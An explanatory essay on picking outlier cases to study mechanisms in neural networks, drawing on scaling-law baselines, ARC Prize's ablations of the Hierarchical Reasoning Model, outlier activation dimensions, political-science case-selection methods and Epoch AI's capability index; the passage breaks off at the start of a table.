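# Choosing outlier cases to find mechanisms in neural networks, and how the baseline decides what counts as an outlier

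## What makes a case an outlier

Outlier selection in neural network research means picking a case that behaves unexpectedly and studying it closely to try to learn how the network works inside. The case can be a whole model, a task, a training run or one part of a network. The baseline is what researchers expected of the case, and it can come from a curve through the results of earlier models, a model's record on other tests, or a general sense of what a network of a given size can do. The residual is the observed value minus the value the baseline predicts, and a case with a large residual is an outlier, or deviant case.

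Researchers need a way to choose which cases to study because nobody designs a network's inner workings. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and training on examples sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called parameters. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand what it has produced. Large models have billions of parameters, and no one can analyse every behaviour of every model.

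In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has, and they claimed it scored 41% on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested HRM on 100 of them that it keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a score of 32%, but still calls the result impressive for such a small model. HRM also solves about 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. Ren and Liu (2026) recount in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that three far larger language models of the time solved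 none of them.

An ordinary 27-million-parameter network would probably fail these puzzles, and taking it apart would give little reason to revise anyone's beliefs. HRM does better than an ordinary network of its size, and whatever causes this might work in other networks too. That is roughly why ARC Prize went beyond its usual score check and asked which component contributed most.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that many well-known surprising results rarely occur in practical systems, and that an explanation of just one such result may be worth no more than the answer to a puzzle. They see real value in a surprising result only when it challenges a broad theory. By their standard, HRM's internals are worth examining if the source of its score tells us something about networks in general.

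### Scaling laws as baselines

"Impressive for its size" is an informal baseline. The most exact baselines in the field are scaling laws, fitted curves that predict performance from the resources that went into a model. Researchers train several models at different scales and measure each one's loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. Then they fit a formula. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give two common forms:

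L(C) = c / C^γ + h

L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

L is the loss. C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training; N is the number of parameters; D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For transformers, the network design behind most language models, C is about 6 × N × D. The other letters are fitted constants. h and e are floors that no amount of scale removes, and γ sets how quickly the loss falls. With no floor and an illustrative γ of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89.

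Without the floor, taking logarithms turns the compute formula into a straight line, log L = log c − γ log C. Researchers still use this version. For example, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits a line to the logs of loss and compute by least squares. Benchmark scores cannot go above 100%, so researchers usually fit them with an S-shaped curve instead.

A model family is a set of models that share a training recipe and come in several sizes. The curve that predicts results from compute differs in slope and starting point between families, so a curve fitted to one family can give wrong predictions for every model in another. Each of those models will then look like an outlier because of its family, not because of anything particular to that model. Ruan and colleagues addressed this by predicting results from a general capability score instead of compute.

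Which models count as outliers also depends on the test. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) regresses scores on the logarithm of model size and finds that size accounts for 81% of the variance in stored factual knowledge, but only about 50% in linguistic competence. Rough arithmetic from the published slopes suggests that the residuals are about the same absolute size for both, and that the percentages differ because the line for factual knowledge is twice as steep. Because the line for linguistic competence is shallower, a small model can come close to a large one on that measure without being an outlier.

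### Mechanisms and ablation

A mechanism is the set of parts and computational steps that produce a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe the search for one as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into components, hypothesise what each one does, and then test those hypotheses. In a transformer, the attention head is one obvious candidate for a component. It moves information between positions in the text, so that a later word can draw on an earlier one. Heads are imperfect units because a single head often has several unrelated functions.

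The most common test is ablation, in which researchers disable or replace a part and see which behaviour changes. HRM suits this test because it has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a slow module and a fast module update a shared internal state. In the outer loop, the model produces a draft answer, computes a score for whether to stop, and, if it continues, repeats the process from where it left off. Wang and colleagues presented the two-speed inner design, which they modelled on the brain, as the main reason for the result.

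ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Without tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. When both were run for a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

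Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built on these ablations in *Less is More* with a simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model. It drops the hierarchy, keeps the outer loop and uses one two-layer network. With 7 million parameters, it reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 (figures repeated in *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), compared with 40% and 5% for HRM. This is good evidence that the hierarchy was dispensable. The new model also shows a limit of ablation, because the recursion inside each pass, which had looked nearly worthless in HRM, mattered a good deal here. HRM's training procedure adjusts the parameters using only the last steps of a pass, which assumes that the internal state has settled by then. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used that shortcut in the new model, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. An ablation measures what a part contributes to one particular network,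 and a different network may make better use of the same part.

Ren and Liu studied what happens inside the outer loop, starting from a second oddity. HRM can solve extremely hard Sudokus and yet fail on one with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles the model often reaches the right answer and then overwrites it, which they traced to the same assumption about settling. Training on partly solved puzzles removed the problem. They also followed the error on individual puzzles from pass to pass. Averaged over all puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as it would if each pass refined the answer a little. On a single puzzle, the error typically stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero almost at once, or the internal state settles on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu call this guessing rather than reasoning. Their methods for giving the model better guesses and more of them raised accuracy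 from 54.5% to 96.9%. The gain fits their account but doesn't prove it on its own, because extra attempts help many kinds of system.

### Typical, extreme, deviant and influential cases

Political scientists have time to study only a few of many countries, just as AI researchers have time to study only a few of many models. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) sets out the standard vocabulary for choosing cases. It first shows by simulation that random selection works badly for small samples. For a variable that runs from 0 to 1, the averages of random samples of 1,000 cases had a standard deviation of about 0.009. For samples of five it was 0.128, so a single sample of five can easily misrepresent the whole. Seawright and Gerring therefore turn to deliberate selection and define several kinds of case, four of which matter here.

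- A typical case lies close to what a general model of the relationship predicts. Researchers use it to check whether the supposed cause really works in the supposed way.
- An extreme case lies far from the average on one variable. Its extremity is |x − x̄| / s, the distance from the mean x̄ in units of the standard deviation s.
- A deviant case has a surprising value given the general model. Its deviance is |y − E(y | x₁, …, x_K)|, the absolute value of the observed outcome y minus the outcome that the model predicts from the variables x₁ to x_K.
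- An influential case is one whose removal would noticeably change the fitted model itself. A common measure is Cook's distance, which combines the size of the residual with how unusual the case's x values are.

People often confuse extreme cases with deviant ones, and an invented example shows the difference. Suppose a group of models averages 52% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a baseline predicts each score from model size.

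| Model | Predicted | Observed | Extremity | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 85% | 84% | 2.1 | 1 point |
| Small | 30% | 50% | 0.1 | 20 points |

The large model has the highest score, but it is a typical case because its size explains that score. The small model is the deviant case, though someone scanning a leaderboard for high scores would pass over it because its score is middling.

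Now suppose the baseline also accounts for the amount of training data. The small model had a great deal of data, so the new baseline predicts 48% for it. The large model also had plenty, and its prediction rises to 96%. The small model is now two points off and the large one twelve, so the large model has replaced the small one as the outlier, although neither score has changed. Seawright and Gerring stress that a case is deviant only relative to a general model, so changing that model will probably change which cases are deviant. They add that a deviant case stops being deviant once a researcher finds the factor that explains it and adds that factor to the model. Conversely, a case can fit a badly specified model exactly and still be unusual in ways that matter.

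How much of an outlier HRM is depends on the baseline. Its residual is large compared with what people expected of 27 million parameters, but only about five points compared with ARC Prize's substitute transformer, a network of the same size in the same training pipeline. Jeffares and van der Schaar make a related point about double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as parameters are added. The second fall surprised people who measured a model's complexity by its parameter count, which may be a poor measure.

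### Extreme values with an ordinary function

Extreme values can also lead to a mechanism, but the mechanism need not be unusual. At each position in a text, a transformer holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each place in the list is a dimension. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied dimensions whose activations are far larger than those of their neighbours. They fed 50,000 passages to eight models and ranked all the activations in the last layer by absolute size. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation fell within the top 1% of that ranking. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions.

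In Seawright and Gerring's terms these are extreme cases, because the rule uses one quantity and doesn't predict it from anything else. But if the baseline is that every dimension resembles the average one, then deviance is distance from the mean, and the extreme cases and the deviant cases are the same.

Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero to find out what they do. In Pythia-12b, an openly available model, zeroing 36 of them lowered accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. Without that comparison, the drop would be hard to interpret. Removing the outlier dimensions also made the model produce a wider range of tokens, 11,116 different ones, up from 7,504. With only the outlier dimensions left, it produced 195, mostly very common words such as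 "the" and "a".

The outlier dimensions make the model favour frequent words by default. At its last step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and these dimensions add a roughly constant amount to the scores of common tokens whatever the context. When Pythia-12b predicted the rarer word "States", correctly or incorrectly, the outlier dimensions still added a lot to the score of "the", but the thousands of other dimensions outweighed them. Favouring frequent words is a sensible default because a few words make up so much of any text. It operates in every ordinary sentence the model processes, so investigating the unusual values led to an explanation of normal behaviour.

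The account holds for five of the eight models. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, zeroing the outlier dimensions barely affected accuracy. In Stable-12b, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the range of predicted tokens shrank instead of growing, and the researchers found no favoured words. All eight models pass the same test for extreme values, so passing it does not establish what the values do. Macocco and colleagues note that in earlier work on BERT, an older kind of language model, removing outliers had the opposite effect and led the model to predict more frequent words. They suggest that the different architecture and the different criteria for an outlier may explain this.

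### What a residual can reflect

A large residual can come from measurement noise, a wrong baseline, or a mechanism that the baseline leaves out. Examining the network's internals is worthwhile only in the third case, and a researcher can't tell from the size of the residual which of the three caused it.

Measurement noise is easy to underestimate. HRM's 32% score comes from 100 puzzles, which gives it a standard error of nearly five points under the simplest statistical assumptions. The score also depends on which puzzles are used. HRM scored 41% on the public set and 32% on the hidden one, a gap that ARC Prize, which had never matched the two sets for difficulty, put on the high side of normal variation. HRM is still unusual for a 27-million-parameter model, but this much variation would be enough to explain a residual of five points.

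A baseline formula can have the wrong shape. *Skaling* (2026) tests several scaling laws on 112 training runs that used more compute than the runs each law was fitted to. Its own formula has an average error of 0.60%. The two-term formula in N and D given above, known as the Chinchilla law, has an average error 3.9 times as large, and it does worst on runs that balance model size and data well. Someone using the Chinchilla law to find outliers could therefore flag a batch of runs that look unusual only because the law's curve bends in the wrong place.

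A case can also look like an outlier because the baseline compares it with the wrong things. HRM trains on the worked examples that come with its test puzzles, though not on the test answers, whereas a large language model normally gets those examples only in its prompt. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when trained on the full data. ARC Prize concluded that HRM belongs with an earlier method by Liao and Gu, which trains from scratch on each puzzle's own examples and scores 21%. HRM's 31% is about ten points higher, which is good but not extraordinary. ARC Prize suspected that even this lead would disappear if HRM had to learn each puzzle separately, but it did not run the experiment.

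For a mechanism that the baseline leaves out, Seawright (2025), in *Case Selection*, a set of lecture slides, offers a short piece of algebra. Let X be the cause in the baseline, Y the outcome, and W something in between through which X has its effect:

W = ν + μX + ω

Y = α + τW + σ

Substituting W into the equation for Y gives Y = (α + τν) + τμX + τω + σ. A baseline that uses only X can predict the first two terms, leaving a residual of τω + σ. For example, X could be training compute, W the strength of some component inside the network, and Y a test score. If the component is stronger than the model's compute would predict, ω is positive and the score is higher by τω. A model with a large residual is therefore a reasonable place to look for the component. But the residual also includes σ, which covers everything else that affects the score, and would include any error in measuring Y.

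To separate these possibilities, researchers can use more test questions or repeated training runs to check for noise, other reasonable baselines to check for a bad fit, and ablation to check for a mechanism. A robust deviant case is one that stays deviant under every baseline the evidence has not ruled out. HRM's two-speed architecture does not meet this standard. The outer loop is a better candidate for study, since removing it lowers performance so much and Jolicoeur-Martineau got a higher score from a smaller network that kept it.

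## What political science found about choosing cases by their residuals

The idea of a robust deviant case comes from political science, where researchers often fit a regression to many cases and then use process tracing on a few of them, which means they follow the events in each case to see how a cause led to an outcome. In *Building on Solid Ground*, Rohlfing and Starke (2013) reviewed seven published studies that combined the two methods. Four reported several regressions, and at least three of those used only one to choose cases. Rohlfing and Starke wanted to know whether the choice of regression mattered.

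### Two baselines for the same parties

They took a dataset by Adams and Somer-Topcu on political parties in 25 democracies between 1945 and 1998. Each of its 1,463 cases is one party at one election, and the outcome is how far the party moved left or right since the election before. The all-parties baseline predicts this from three things:

shift = 0.06 + 0.19 × (rivals' average shift last time) − 0.37 × (party's own shift last time) + 0.49 × (shift in public opinion)

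The party-family baseline adds a fourth predictor, the average shift of parties from the same ideological family, with a coefficient of 0.14. Adding it lowers the coefficient on rivals' shifts from 0.19 to 0.13 and barely changes the others. The all-parties baseline explains 30% of the variance, and the party-family baseline explains 31%.

Rohlfing and Starke judge that the two baselines fit equally well, but the party-family baseline does better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra variables. Lower is better, and the party-family baseline scores 12,228 against 12,241 for the all-parties baseline. By a common rule of thumb, a gap of more than ten is strong evidence against the higher-scoring model. A second criterion, the BIC, seems to favour the all-parties baseline, but the reported figure is probably a misprint. Recalculated from the AIC,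 the BIC also favours the party-family baseline, at about 12,254 against 12,262. A strict reader could therefore drop the all-parties baseline, but the example still shows how much the list of outliers changes between two baselines that are almost the same.

To separate typical cases from deviant ones, Rohlfing and Starke use a prediction interval, the range in which the baseline expects a single new observation to fall:

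ŷ ± t × √(s² + SE(ŷ)²)

Here ŷ is the predicted value, s is the usual size of a residual, and SE(ŷ) is the uncertainty about the fitted line at that point. The multiplier t sets the coverage and is about 1.65 for a 90% interval. Cases inside the interval are called typical, and cases outside it are called deviant. Even with a sound baseline, about one case in ten will fall outside a 90% interval, and a baseline that fits badly need not produce more deviant cases, because its interval is wider. The number of deviant cases is therefore weak evidence about whether anything unusual is happening.

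| | Typical under all-parties | Deviant under all-parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical under party-family** | 1,313 | 9 |
| **Deviant under party-family** | 10 | 131 |

If a researcher randomly picks one of the 140 cases that are deviant under the all-parties baseline, the chance that it is typical under the party-family baseline is 9/140, or about 6%. If they pick from the 141 cases that are deviant under the party-family baseline, the chance that it is typical under the all-parties baseline is 10/141, or about 7%.

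Many researchers don't draw cases at random, though. Seawright and Gerring advise taking the case with the largest residual. Under the all-parties baseline that is Finland's Social Democratic Party in 1983, and under the party-family baseline it is Maki, an Israeli communist party, in 1969. Rohlfing and Starke conclude that the rule has no basis when the top case changes like this. That seems too harsh, since a case can stop having the largest residual and still lie far outside both intervals. But for someone with time for only one case study, the choice of baseline would determine which party and country they studied.

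Only 19 of the 1,463 cases are disputed, but Rohlfing and Starke call this a favourable example, in which every coefficient keeps its sign and significance. They expect the disputed group to be much larger when the regressions differ more. The two baselines for HRM in the previous section differed much more than these regressions do.

### Finding robust deviant cases

Rohlfing and Starke propose a procedure with four steps.

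1. Fit all the regressions that current theory and good statistical practice support.
2. Use diagnostic checks and criteria such as the AIC to eliminate as many of them as possible.
3. Classify every case under each remaining regression, using a chosen prediction interval. A case is robust typical if it is typical under all of them, robust deviant if it is deviant under all of them, and non-robust otherwise.
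4. Choose cases for close study only from the two robust groups.

The result depends on which regressions are chosen at the first step. If they all omit the same important variable, they can all misclassify a case in the same way. Agreement among regressions is also weaker evidence when they are similar, as the two party baselines are. The procedure also does not detect measurement error, which Rohlfing and Starke mention as a possible source of deviance but do not pursue.

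Rohlfing and Starke think that closely studying the omitted non-robust cases, on which the baselines disagree, would not show which baseline is right, because such a study covers only a handful of cases and can only hint that a variable matters. To find out whether parties really respond to their own ideological family, researchers need a test on the whole dataset.

For the same reason, they distrust an argument popular with some methodologists, that a variable must belong in the model if adding it turns a deviant case typical. As the previous section explained, a deviant case becomes typical once researchers add the factor that explains it, but the converse doesn't follow. In the party data, adding the family variable turned nine deviant cases typical, but it also turned ten typical cases deviant. Nobody would treat those ten as evidence against the variable, so it is inconsistent to treat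 the nine as evidence for it. An extra variable usually absorbs some of the variance by luck, even if no mechanism connects it to the outcome, so some residuals will shrink.

### Discovery and estimation

A robust deviant case is not necessarily the best case to study. Two articles in the same 2016 issue of *Sociological Methods & Research* used simulations to test the common rules for selecting cases and reached different conclusions.

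Seawright (2016), in *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, was interested in discovery, meaning the chance that a close study turns up something the regression missed. A companion chapter, *Case Selection after Regression* (2016), lists what a researcher might be hoping to find:

- errors in measuring the cause or the outcome
- an omitted variable
- the pathway from cause to outcome
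- the reasons why an effect is stronger in some cases than in others
- a case whose effect is close to the average

Seawright treats each selection rule as an algorithm that takes in regression results and returns a case, and judges it by its statistical properties instead of by the famous studies that used it. Choosing deviant cases and choosing cases with extreme values on the main cause worked best across a broad range of goals. Typical cases, cases with extreme outcomes and closely matched cases were much less useful.

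Some algebra in Seawright's lecture slides shows why both rules are needed. Suppose a confounder Z, a variable that influences both the cause X and the outcome Y, is missing from the regression. The residual is then

e = d + γZ̃, where Z̃ = Z − E(Z | X)

Here γ is the strength of Z's effect on the outcome and d is everything else. The regression attributes to X the part of Z that rises and falls with X, so the residual contains only the part of Z that is unusual for a case with that value of X. For example, suppose larger language models also tend to have better training data. A regression of scores on size will attribute much of the data's effect to size, and that part of the effect will be missing from the residuals. The role of data would be easier to notice in the largest models than in the models with the largest residuals. Seawright rates deviant cases "good" for finding pathways and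 errors in measuring the outcome, but only "mixed" for finding confounders and errors in measuring the cause. He rates cases with an extreme value of the cause "good" for everything except finding errors in measuring the outcome.

Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, instead aimed to estimate the average effect of a cause. As Humphreys and Jacobs (2023) describe the design in *Integrated Inferences*, a textbook on causal models, Herron and Quinn simulated datasets of 10,000 cases in which the cause and the outcome were each either present or absent. A selection rule then picked between one and 20 cases. They assumed that studying a case closely reveals its causal type with certainty, meaning what would have happened both with the cause and without it. In many of the analyses, they measured how far the resulting estimate was from the true effect.

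Herron and Quinn compared nine rules for choosing cases. Simple random sampling, choosing influential cases, and choosing diverse cases, which cover the range of values in the data, generally did better than most of the others. For a study of only one or two cases, drawing them from the most common of the four combinations of cause and outcome worked about as well. They recommend abandoning several popular rules that work well only in unusual situations.

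Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in goals, which Herron and Quinn's setting illustrates. Suppose the outcome usually goes along with the cause. The deviant cases are then those with the cause but no outcome, or the outcome but no cause. If the cause produces the outcome in a given case, that case will always show both or neither, so it is never deviant. A researcher who studied only deviant cases would therefore estimate an average effect of zero or below, however strong the true effect was. Yet those cases could be ideal for finding what blocks the cause, or what else produces the outcome. Seawright's slides also separate the two goals, and discuss Herron and Quinn under "confirmation" rather than discovery.

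Seawright and Gerring had warned against random selection for small samples, but Herron and Quinn rank it among the best methods, and the goals don't fully explain this difference. Both can be right, because random selection can perform poorly in small samples and still beat most other methods. A small random sample is imprecise but unbiased, whereas a deliberate rule can be badly biased no matter how many cases it supplies.

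Herron and Quinn's assumption that researchers can observe a case's causal type directly is harder to accept, because in practice researchers have to infer it from clues. Humphreys and Jacobs drop this assumption and find that the best case to study depends on what the researcher already believes. In one of their examples, a background condition K affects how the cause works. When the cause is absent, the outcome occurs exactly when K is absent, so anyone who knows the outcome already knows K and learns nothing by checking it. When the cause and the outcome are both present, checking K shows whether the cause produced the outcome. Under different assumed probabilities, cases with both the cause and the outcome become useless to study, while cases with neither become informative.

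They also work through a small dataset of six cases with a weak positive correlation. They assume that the cause can act only through one intermediate step and that no step can have a negative effect. If the researcher checks the intermediate step in two cases, the expected variance of the estimated average effect is 0.0151 when both cases lie on the regression line and 0.0173 when both lie off it. Cases on the line give a more precise estimate here because, under these assumptions, the cause cannot have had any effect in a case with the cause but no outcome. If negative effects are allowed, checking the intermediate step in any one case doesn't change the estimate, so a single observation inside a case is informative only if the researcher already knows something about how the parts work.

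This is one reason not to choose cases by formula alone. In *Selecting Cases for Intensive Analysis*, Gerring and Cojocaru (2016) think selection by algorithm is valuable in some circumstances, but should probably not determine the final choice unless the researcher is selecting a medium-sized sample.

### The two parts of a residual

A case may be deviant because the mechanism under study is unusually strong or weak there, or because of something unrelated. Hertog (2021) bases the argument of *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously* on this distinction, calling the first source of deviance causal process error and the second background error. For example, schooling might do less for economic growth in one country than elsewhere because formal education displaces a productive tradition of craftsmanship, which is causal process error. Bad weather that reduces growth without changing the effect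 of schooling is background error. The residual is the sum of the two.

If schooling had the same effect in every country, the residual would consist only of background error. The mechanism would then be equally visible in every country with the same amount of schooling, and researchers would have no reason to prefer typical cases to deviant ones. The standard advice to study typical cases therefore makes sense only if effects vary.

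How much does a residual reveal about the mechanism? Call the causal process error c and the background error b, with standard deviations σ_c and σ_b. If they are independent and normally distributed, a case with residual r has an expected causal process error of

E(c | r) = r × σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_b²)

When the two parts vary equally, the mechanism accounts for half of the residual on average. When σ_c is small, we can learn almost nothing about the mechanism from even a huge residual.

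Hertog simulated 10,000 cases with the equation y = −1.5 + x + c + b, where x runs from 0 to 3 and the errors c and b each have a standard deviation of 0.71, giving a combined residual with a standard deviation of 1. In typical cases, with residuals smaller than 0.5, the causal process error averaged 0.41 in absolute size. It averaged 0.51 for residuals between 0.5 and 1, and 1.18 for residuals above 2. By this measure, typical cases are only slightly more representative than moderately deviant ones. A typical case can have an untypical mechanism because the two errors may be large and cancel out.

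The direction of the residual matters more. Hertog counted how often c fell below −0.71, low enough to remove nearly half of the effect even where x is at its maximum.

| Size of residual | Outcome weaker than predicted | Outcome stronger than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 1 to 2 | 50.6% | 0.4% |
| Over 2 | 81.8% | 0.0% |

Hertog recommends testing an existing hypothesis about a mechanism on what he calls reinforcing outliers, cases whose outcome is stronger than the baseline predicts. The danger in testing a hypothesis on a chosen case is a false negative, where the mechanism happens to be weak or absent in that case and the researcher wrongly concludes that it doesn't exist in general. In a reinforcing outlier, the mechanism is likely to be at least as strong as usual, so if it is missing there, it probably isn't common elsewhere.

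Researchers who start without a hypothesis also risk a false positive, in which they correctly identify a process in the case but wrongly assume that it operates in other cases too. Reinforcing outliers make this more likely, because some peculiarity of the case may have made the outcome so strong. Typical cases reduce that risk but bring back the risk of a false negative. Hertog leaves the choice to the researcher, but suggests that a reinforcing outlier is worth the risk if follow-up studies are planned and that a typical case is safer if only one case study is ever likely.

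He uses an urn of 300 numbered balls to explain why a prior hypothesis helps. If someone names a number in advance and the first ball drawn has it, the number is probably on many of the balls, since a number on only one ball would have a 1 in 300 chance of being drawn first. If nobody named a number, the first ball gives no information about the rest.

Studying a second case can also help. Hertog paired cases from opposite ends of the range of x, so that the baseline predicted very different outcomes. Among pairs with residuals between 1 and 2, the causal process errors removed at least two-thirds of the expected contrast in 3.5% of those chosen at random, and in none of those chosen because their outcomes were even further apart than predicted.

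Hertog's argument supports Seawright's preference for deviant cases when looking for pathways, but only for those that deviate in the right direction. It is less favourable to Herron and Quinn's goal of estimating an average effect, because Hertog considers estimates from a few case studies highly unreliable if effects vary from case to case. His own percentages depend on weighting the two kinds of error equally, which he admits is arbitrary. He sees no obvious way to measure the real proportions, because nobody can observe the same country over the same years both with and without the extra schooling.

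### Cases that researchers can rerun

Researchers can often make that comparison with a neural network, because an ablation directly measures a component's effect in one network. ARC Prize used ablation to measure the effect of HRM's outer loop, so it did not have to infer that effect from the size of the model's residual. Repeating the same ablation on other networks would show how much the effect varies, which is the causal process error that Hertog could only assume. Retraining a network with a different random seed shows how much its score varies by chance.

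False negatives are less of a worry with small neural networks. A political scientist may spend years on one country and needs to pick one where the mechanism is likely to be visible, whereas someone with access to ten small networks can test all ten. False positives are still a problem. Similar components can matter a great deal in one network and very little in another, as with HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model, so a mechanism found in an outlier may be peculiar to it. To find out, researchers need to run the same ablation on typical networks too.

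Researchers also can't always afford to retrain a model. ARC Prize had to train separate versions of HRM to learn that its outer loop helped mainly during training, which was practical because the model has only 27 million parameters. For the largest language models, a training run is too expensive to repeat just to test one factor. Researchers can still disable parts of the finished model, but changing how it was trained is almost as impractical as rerunning a country's history.

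An ablation can't show which baseline is right either, so Rohlfing and Starke's procedure applies to networks without much change. Scaling laws fitted in different ways can serve as the competing regressions. The prediction intervals need more care, because models from the same family share a training recipe and tend to miss the prediction in the same direction. Ten models from one family that all fall outside the interval may amount to only one independent outlier. Even with fifty unrelated models and a sound baseline, about five would fall outside a 90% interval by chance and be labeled deviant.

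Retraining a model can test a proposed explanation better than adjusting the baseline can. Suppose a small model scores far above what its scaling law predicts, and the gap disappears once the baseline includes the quality of the training data. By Rohlfing and Starke's argument, that alone is weak evidence that data quality caused the high score. But if the model is small enough to retrain, researchers can train it on ordinary data and see whether its score falls.

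## Models that depart from a general capability score

Few organisations could afford to retrain the largest language models, but researchers have run many of these models on the same public benchmarks. They can therefore predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others, instead of from its size or training compute. Under this baseline, a model that is good at everything is a typical case, however small it is. A deviant case is a model that is much better or worse at one kind of task than expected from its other scores.

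Such predictions work because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

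### Estimating the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general capability score that combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Every model gets one number for its ability, and every benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

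score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.

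Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which keeps the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores small, and added a mild penalty on large values. A benchmark gets a high difficulty estimate if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

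The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate (179 + 38 + 38 − 2), or about one for every five scores. The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even when its own benchmark scores have not changed.

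On the original scale, Ho and colleagues estimate an ability of 1.97 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.8 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of σ(4 × 0.17), or 66%, for Claude and σ(4 × 0.85), or 97%, for GPT-5. If Claude scores 76%, its residual is +10 points. GPT-5 can't have a residual above about +3 points on this benchmark because scores stop at 100%. Positive residuals are therefore hard to see when a model's predicted score is near 100%, and negative ones are hard to see when it is near 0%.

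Some residuals come from the shape of the curve. The logistic curve starts at 0%, but random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so very weak models tend to score above the curve on such a test. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep very strong models below the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well. If a model is an outlier under only one of the two shapes, the choice of shape may well be the cause.

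### Residuals that follow the developer

The single ability number predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues found that some of the exceptions depend on who made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores lower. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse.

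Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for image tasks. Differences in testing probably don't explain the coding result, because Epoch ran SWE-bench Verified itself with a consistent setup, but the GeoBench results came from an outside source. Two benchmarks are also a small sample of coding and vision tasks.

Epoch AI now publishes something close to a residual for whole subject areas. Each of its domain indexes uses only benchmarks from one area, such as mathematics or software engineering, and is on the same scale as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model that scores 160 overall. The five-point gap slightly understates how much the model's mathematics results differ from its other results, because the mathematics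 benchmarks also count towards the general index. The gap may also rest on very little data, since a domain index needs only two benchmarks.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis (PCA) to look for such patterns across many benchmarks at once. PCA gives each benchmark a weight and adds up a model's weighted scores to produce one number. The first component uses the weights that make this number vary most between models. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the first.

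PCA needs a table without gaps, and most models have results on only some benchmarks. Epoch kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch used the best one. It then filled each gap using the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closer ones.

The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model's score on it is close to a plain average of its benchmark scores. This is again the general capability dimension. The second component has both positive and negative weights, and seven benchmarks account for more than 80% of the total weight.

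| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
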